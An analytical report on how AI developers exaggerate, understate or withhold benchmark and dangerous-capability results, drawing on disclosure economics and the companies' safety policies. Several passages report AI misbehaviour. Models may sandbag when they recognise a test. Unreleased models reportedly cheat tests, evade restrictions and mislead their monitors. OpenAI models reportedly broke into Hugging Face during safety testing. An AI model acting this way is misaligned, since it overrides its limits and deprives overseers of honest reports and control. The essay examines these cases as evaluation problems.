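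Singh and colleagues also argue that Arena gives large companies valuable training data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to live voting. That objection is fair, but practice on visitors' requests probably gives some advantage. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena earns money from AI developers.

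### The two faults in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can inflate scores even when nobody intends it. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from bug reports in 12 public Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. The original fixes are on the open internet, where AI developers collect training data, so the model may have trained on them.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its engineers had first suspected that models were failing tasks unfairly, which would make scores too low. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the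 task description never mentioned.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

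Bad tests lower the scores and memorised answers raise them, and OpenAI did not estimate the net effect. If all 31 of those GPT-5.2 successes came from memory, they would account for about six percentage points of its score. The comparison between companies is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether the three models memorised the same number of answers. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", yet CAISI used it two months after the audit to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro.

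### How large the inflation is

Sam Donahue, a fellow at the research programme SPAR, made the broadest estimate by comparing developers' own scores with outside testers' scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese laboratories.

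The method has several weaknesses. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and sometimes also judged whether the test conditions were comparable. If it wrongly matched two versions of a model, the difference between their scores could be counted as exaggeration. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems, including arbitrary rules for outliers and a bias towards models that reason at length. The page also describes an example with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 5.0.

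The finding about the two countries is weaker than it sounds. SPAR's home page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. Neither is statistically significant, but a sample of 194 pairs spread over many companies could easily miss a moderate difference. The data don't support the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate more, but they also don't show that the two groups exaggerate equally.

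A five-point gap also doesn't necessarily mean that developers cheated, because an outside tester can get a lower score by running a model badly. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, depending on which technical interface the tester used. But SPAR's comparison cannot detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers scores too high no matter who tests it, so the gap stays the same.

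Epoch AI found much less inflation on GPQA-Diamond. It compared its own results with the published scores of eight leading models, one per developer, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test for each model could detect only differences of about four to six points or more. But the seven scores that developers had reported themselves averaged only about one point higher than Epoch AI's. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score was just 2.8 points higher.

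Both studies may be right, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with few settings to adjust, while agent tests give developers much more room to choose settings that raise their scores. A reader could take a developer's GPQA-Diamond score nearly at face value and allow for a larger error on a coding or office-work benchmark. Deducting five points from every published score would be hard to justify.

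### Why weak companies can stay silent

In theory, competition exposes companies that hide bad results. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) credits this argument to the economists Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose companies' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, and customers pay more for a higher one.

Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, customers assume each company has the average score, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies have scores from 0 to 50, and customers who realise this assume 25. Companies above 25 then publish, the assumed score of the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. It would make selective reporting pointless, because customers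 would treat every missing score as a bad one.

Publishing costs stop the process early. Suppose publishing costs as much as a company would earn from 10 extra points. If every company below some cutoff t stays silent, customers assume a score of t/2 for them. A company at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Customers therefore assume that silent companies would have scored 10. In general the cutoff is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 points nobody publishes. Customers may not know how much publishing would cost a particular company, which makes its silence harder to interpret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that this uncertainty can even lead companies to systematically publish unfavourable news.

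Customers also learn less from a company's silence if they can't tell whether it ran the test. Suppose a quarter of companies never ran it, and their scores would have had the same spread as the others'. The cutoff is now 33. A third of the tested companies score below it and stay silent, and they make up another quarter of all companies. Half of the silent companies are then untested and would have averaged 50, while the other half have scores that average about 17. Customers assume the overall average of 33 for every silent company, so one that scored 5 benefits because they can't tell it from an untested one. If q is the share of untested companies, the cutoff is 100√q / (1 + √q).

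This second problem is probably more important for AI. SPAR counted 291 benchmarks, and no company runs them all, so a missing score rarely looks suspicious unless every competitor reports that test. A short list of standard benchmarks would make bad results harder to hide, but developers would also know exactly which tests to train for.

The argument also assumes that customers can verify what a company publishes. If they can't, a company with a score of 30 can claim 90, so sensible customers will ignore all such claims. Customers could verify Arena's scores but not the number of private attempts behind them. Someone looking at a score of 1417 could not tell whether it was the developer's only entry or the best of 27, and a developer that had entered only once had no easy way to prove it.

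*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) points out that unraveling is often incomplete in ordinary markets too. Makers of healthy food tend to print nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. In a race for a new technology, a company may even stay silent because it is doing well. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether a research problem is solvable. A firm that solves it early announces the result, but one that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping its discouraged rival will give up.

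### Exaggerating a rival's progress

A company may want customers to think it is ahead and politicians to think its lead is in danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) collects examples going back to 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

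Companies have used the AI race with China to argue for different policies. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, where its requests included faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

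None of this proves that the speakers were insincere, and Transformer acknowledges that some of them believe what they said. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's China policy, so the same funder has backed both the race argument and one of its critics.

The industry answers that the competition is real. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed the race to be "very competitive". Measurements by outsiders support him. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, notes that the two countries have swapped the lead on Arena several times. In March 2026 the best American model led there by 39 points, so voters would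 choose its answer over the best Chinese model's about 56% of the time.

These results rebut the claim that companies invented a Chinese competitor, but Transformer's main objection is about China's goals. The government's AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather computing power for one giant project. Models a few months behind the frontier are equally consistent with that strategy and with a race to AGI, so benchmark scores can't show which one China is pursuing. The scores also can't show whether a law like SB 1047 would have slowed American companies enough to matter.

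### What the law can reach

American consumer law prohibits claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Securities law similarly protects investors through Rule 10b-5, which prohibits companies, including privately owned ones, from making false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with a sale of shares. Courts tend to excuse vague boasts such as "our most capable model yet", but a score on a named test is a specific claim that can be false.

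Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never mentions a bad score is therefore fairly safe, but one that advertises the best of 27 scores as if it were the only one takes a greater risk. An investor would still have to prove that the omission mattered and that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Meta's mention of an "experimental chat version" would help its defence in such a case.

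Regulators have applied these rules to claims about what AI products can do. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said Workado had developed the detector for academic writing and that independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text. In 2024 the FTC challenged IntelliVision's claims that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. None of these companies made frontier models, and all four settled, so their cases produced no court ruling on when a selectively reported benchmark score becomes deceptive.

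## Why results are understated or withheld

A high score helps sell a model, but on a test for dangerous capabilities it can cost the developer money. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold may have to add safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use it. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A low score avoids those costs, and it can also calm the public and keep a rival from learning how strong the developer is.

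Developers also have defensible reasons for publishing less. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help other people do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Readers can't easily tell which reason applies to a particular gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

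### What a low score can mean

If a developer reports that its new model solved only 10% of a set of hacking tasks, the low score could have several explanations. The testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. The developer may have run a better test, got 60% and left that result out. It may have removed hacking material from the training data, so that the model really is bad at hacking. Or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a check for this, according to TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

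A published score of 10% could reflect weak elicitation, a concealed higher result, or an ability the developer removed, so outsiders need other evidence to find the cause. Better tools and more time would raise the score if elicitation was weak. An outside tester with full access could expose a concealed result. If the developer removed the ability, the score should stay low until someone trains the model on the missing material.

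The clearest public examples of concealment are omitted results. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyberattack risks, but it did not publish the results. That doesn't show the results were bad, since Meta might have skipped publication to save effort or keep the tests secret.

### Weak elicitation

Developers have the most access to their models, yet outsiders have sometimes got much higher scores from them. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for its Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had measured 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. But its next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored only 0.24 in its own tests, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, the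 score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but the original tests had been too weak to show that.

The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test when its model had one attempt, and later about 0.72 when it had several. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often more realistic when they allow repeated attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.

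Outside testers could catch more of these errors if they still got weeks with each new model, but they sometimes get only days. Harder tests are also becoming expensive to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a tougher version of a popular cyber benchmark, based on serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in July 2026 that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Twenty tasks would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp also couldn't publish the tasks without showing attackers flaws that might still be unpatched.

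Precautions during testing can also lower scores. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Isolating models more tightly is an obvious response, but isolated models lack the internet access and outside tools that a real attacker might give them.

Claude Fable 5, the public version of a restricted Anthropic model, has safeguards covering biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by TheZvi, reports that roughly 5% of ordinary requests triggered these safeguards, and that a wide range of biology questions went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. An outsider who tests Fable 5 on biology could therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8.

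Weak elicitation also distorts comparisons between countries. UK AISI acknowledges that its cyber tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do. Since the strongest of these models are Chinese, the tests may make the American lead look a little longer than it is.

### A real reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it had deliberately made worse at hacking. During development, Moonshot found that cyber-related text and exercises in finding software flaws had gotten into two stages of training. It removed them from both and kept the general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

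Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal benchmark in which models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%, while the released model scored 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded four times out of five. The Next Web gives the predecessor's score as 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. General coding skill probably accounts for much of what remained, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program.

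If Moonshot had published only the 81%, outsiders could not have told whether it had removed an ability, built a weaker model or run a weaker test. They can tell from the second score. Publishing both scores also lets Moonshot show restraint to governments while showing customers and rivals what it could have released.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. Ordinary safeguards offer little protection in an open-weight model because users can remove them. Leaving a skill out of training is harder to reverse, though someone with suitable data and enough computing power could still train the model in it. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week before the announcement, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities. But training a model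 of this size takes longer than a week, so the published draft can't have prompted the filtering.

### How developers explain strong scores

A developer can publish a strong score and still understate the danger by concluding, without good reason, that the model is below the threshold. The reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 were criticized for rarely explaining this conclusion. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as nearly saturated, and on the other three o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its "high risk" threshold, without saying what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the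 thresholds meant.

The companies may still have been right. Someone who correctly answers questions about laboratory work may be unable to do the work, so a model can beat experts on a written test without being much help to a terrorist. But readers could not check that reasoning because the reports did not spell it out.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards partly answer the complaint by giving reasons that a biologist could dispute. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of biological and chemical danger. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at the lower level and admits some uncertainty. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion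 because the new model shared several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These reasons are less useful to someone who wants to know in advance which score would put a model at CB-2, since the cards' summaries base the conclusion on expert judgement about weaknesses.

Anthropic also changed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed it to only whether a model could replace scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, TheZvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and ignores other obstacles that a model might help someone overcome. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card for Opus 4.8. In a later review, *Anthropic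 Risk Report*, TheZvi accepts expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic looks at nothing else.

The wording of the threshold for AI research matters just as much. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below it partly because its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but that estimate covered newer models, so it doesn't contradict the Opus 5.5 card. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to AI's help. But even a doubled pace would not meet Anthropic's criterion if part of the increase came from extra staff or computing power.

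### When revealing a strength pays

Armed forces have long had to choose between showing a strength and hiding it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not announced it yet. But some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. If a navy reveals that it can track a rival's submarines by a particular noise, the rival will try to make them quieter.

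Scholars have mostly emphasised reasons for keeping such capabilities secret. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime competition also gives states reasons to reveal them, because a rival can't be impressed by a strength it doesn't know about. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and the rival might not be able to counter it.

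A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Let V be what the capability is worth in a war, p the chance of war, c the added chance that the rival counters the capability once it knows about it, and s the share of V that a substitute would preserve. Revealing then has an expected cost of

p × c × (1 − s) × V

and it pays if the political gain is larger. Suppose V is 100, p is 20%, c is 50% and there is no substitute. The cost is 10, so a political gain worth 5 would not justify revealing the capability. If a substitute would preserve 80% of the value, the cost falls to 2 and revealing pays. It also falls to 2 if there is no substitute but c is only 10%.

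Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal just enough to make a rival spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) warn in *Correspondence* that technology could spread. This danger is especially relevant to AI, where a rival may respond by copying an ability instead of countering it. A score alone gives the rival less to copy than a description of the training method, but it still shows that the result is achievable.

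Anthropic departed from the military pattern with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it wanted others to develop countermeasures. The model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic announced this, demonstrated it publicly and gave cybersecurity firms access so that they could repair the software, as TheZvi describes in *Claude Mythos*. A government that planned to use the flaws for spying would have wanted them left unrepaired.

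### One statement, two audiences

A developer's test results reach customers and regulators at the same time. Customers pay more for a model they believe is strong, but regulators may impose duties on its developer. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes this kind of situation for "cheap talk", meaning statements that can be made without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify.

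In the model, a sender knows which of two states is true, and each of two audiences chooses between two actions. Here the sender is a developer that knows whether its AI system is strong (state 1) or weak (state 2). The audiences are customers, who decide whether to buy, and regulators, who decide whether to impose duties. Let v₁ be the developer's gain from customers when the system is strong and they believe it is strong rather than weak. Let v₂ be its gain from customers when the system is weak and they believe it is weak rather than strong. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains from regulators. A negative value means that the developer would rather lie to that audience in that state.

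The developer can speak credibly to customers in private only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and to regulators in private only if neither w₁ nor w₂ is. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the gains add up. It can be credible if

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose a developer with a strong model earns 10 if customers believe it is strong. A developer with a weak model earns only 4 from the same belief, because disappointed customers soon leave. If regulators believe the model is strong, they impose duties that cost the developer b. A developer whose model everyone believes is weak earns nothing and bears no cost. Then v₁ = 10, v₂ = −4, w₁ = −b and w₂ = b. If developers could speak to each audience privately, they would all tell customers that their models are strong and regulators that they are weak, so neither audience would learn anything. If they had to make one public statement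 to both audiences, both kinds of developer would do better by telling the truth as long as b is between 4 and 10. The table shows what a developer would earn by claiming its model is strong if both audiences believed it.

| Cost of duties (b) | Earnings if the model is strong | Earnings if the model is weak | Best public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Every developer claims strength |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Each developer tells the truth |
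| 12 | −2 | −8 | Every developer claims weakness |

Developers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate results when duties cost little and to understate them when duties cost a lot. There is a range of costs between these in which they report honestly, but only because customers pay more for a strong model than for a weak one with exaggerated results. If customers paid 10 for either, developers would report honestly only if the duties cost exactly 10.

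Farrell and Gibbons call the middle row "mutual discipline", because each audience keeps the developer honest with the other. There are four other cases. In one, the sender can speak honestly in every setting, and in another, in none. In the remaining two, the sender can be honest in private with one audience but not with the other. If that honest relationship matters more, it keeps public statements honest too ("one-sided discipline"). If the temptation to deceive the other audience is stronger, public statements lose their credibility ("subversion"). For example, a developer might tell a government tester about a dangerous ability in private but deny it when rivals are listening. Classified tests avoid that problem but leave the public uninformed.

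Silence can be better for the developer than any statement. Suppose customers who hear nothing buy the model anyway, and regulators who hear nothing impose no duties. If duties cost 6, a developer with a strong model earns 10 by staying silent and 4 by telling the truth. One with a weak model earns 4 by staying silent and nothing by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and keeps both by not saying who will get it.

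Regulators could change this by imposing duties on every developer that publishes nothing. A developer with a weak model would then lose 2 units of payoff by staying silent, so it would say its model is weak, and regulators could infer that the silent developers had strong models. This resembles the unraveling argument about companies that hide bad scores, except that here nobody has to verify the statement.

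Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory for their paper *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. They found that senders passed on more information in games where theory allows honest communication, and that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first. The results support the general mechanism but can't show how large the effect is for AI companies.

Real test results differ from the theoretical model partly because many thresholds depend directly on the score, so a published number can trigger duties whether or not the regulator believes it. Farrell and Gibbons noticed a similar complication in accounting. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms kept an accounting method that produced higher reported profits and probably raised their taxes. One explanation is that they wanted to impress the stock market, but their tax bills depended directly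 on the profits they reported.

A developer can also offer each audience a different test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding, mathematics and professional work, and also concludes that the model can't replace scarce weapons experts. Both statements may well be true. But the more easily a developer can separate commercial capabilities from dangerous ones, the less its need to impress customers deters it from understating the dangerous ones to regulators. The separation has limits because many skills serve both purposes. For example, a developer that advertised the world's best programming model would struggle to persuade anyone that the model couldn't find a software flaw.

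### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios published an account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on information from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Business Today's summary, *'Stop training new models'*, reports that these models are far more capable than the public ones and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. Models trained with rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat the tests and get around restrictions, and the most advanced ones reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop.

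The companies say they hold models back for safety reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A model that deceives its monitors can do harm inside the company too. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some newer models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Another option under discussion is to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

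A company that holds back a finished model can lose some of its lead over competitors. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. But a company can also benefit from withholding a model, because its own researchers can use it while competitors cannot. Anthropic already blocks Fable 5 from helping with some work on frontier models, partly so that rivals can't use it for that work. Caution and commercial interest can therefore both lead a company to withhold a model, and an outsider who knows only that it wasn't released can't tell which was the reason.

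Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give them ongoing access similar to an employee's, including to training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic began doing this with a team from METR in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but readers will still depend on what it is allowed to disclose.

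Companies can also reveal an unreleased model's strength by publishing results it helped produce. According to Daily Sabah, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced with the help of an unreleased Claude model. OpenAI likewise used an unreleased model to help prove results on hundreds of other problems. Rivals could infer from these proofs that both companies had exceptionally strong mathematical models, but without access they could not test the models or train their own on the outputs.

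## How competing companies, investors and the public react

A strong result from one AI company can lead its rivals to release their own models sooner. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it on social media and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising and other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Training a model takes much longer than that, so Google's results could have affected only the release's timing and final adjustments.

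Companies also treat rivals' scores as targets. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, compete for the longest METR time horizon. In January, one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, but a company that hurries a release because a rival is 10% ahead is probably responding to noise.

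A company that slows down has to guess what its rivals are doing. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

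InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards with capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

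### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The safety policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all take rivals into account. OpenAI and Google can accept weaker safeguards if a comparable model is already available with few protections. Anthropic has instead promised to delay its work in certain situations.

| Policy | What the company has to find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area |
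| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Google may judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can |
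| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the change only if the company can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. OpenAI would need evidence that the rival's model has reached one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, and that it lacks comparable safeguards. A capability evaluation can establish only the danger level. The danger level and the lack of safeguards are both easiest to establish for an open-weight model, which anyone can test. If a rival keeps a model internal, OpenAI could rarely confirm either.

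OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. If the rival's model is open-weight, almost any safeguard is more protective than none, so only the judgement about overall risk seriously restrains OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

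OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about rivals' safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to make a special announcement when it does this.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as one of several factors in deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, for example for weapons or hacking. Google sets no standard of proof for its assessment of those models and does not promise to disclose when they influence a decision. It can also accept its protection against model theft if that protection is at least as strong as what others use for similar models. Google's justification is that some safeguards do little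 for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

That reasoning is sound if the company has judged its rival correctly. But a contaminated test could make an unprotected rival model look able to plan a sophisticated cyberattack. The company might then release its own model with weaker safeguards, believing that attackers already have this ability. If the rival's model actually lacks it, the company would be the first to supply it. The judgment also depends on which tests the company chooses. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another, and each company decides for itself which set shows that a rival is "similarly capable".

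According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

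The two remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model would also count if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by TheZvi, thinks Anthropic appears to have met this second condition already. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on what it believes about its competitors.

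Anthropic has to delay as the leader only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. A strong result from OpenAI, even an exaggerated one, could therefore release Anthropic from this commitment. A competitor that hid its strength might keep Anthropic waiting in the mistaken belief that it was ahead. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so it doesn't apply if even one is careless. If several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It later chose to delay training by six weeks, and says that no safety incident prompted the decision.

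### The DeepSeek R1 shock

The best-known market reaction to an AI result began with a cost figure that few investors noticed at first. In a technical report published in late December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

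On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before answering, and published its weights. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 21 January, President Trump announced Stargate alongside Altman, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

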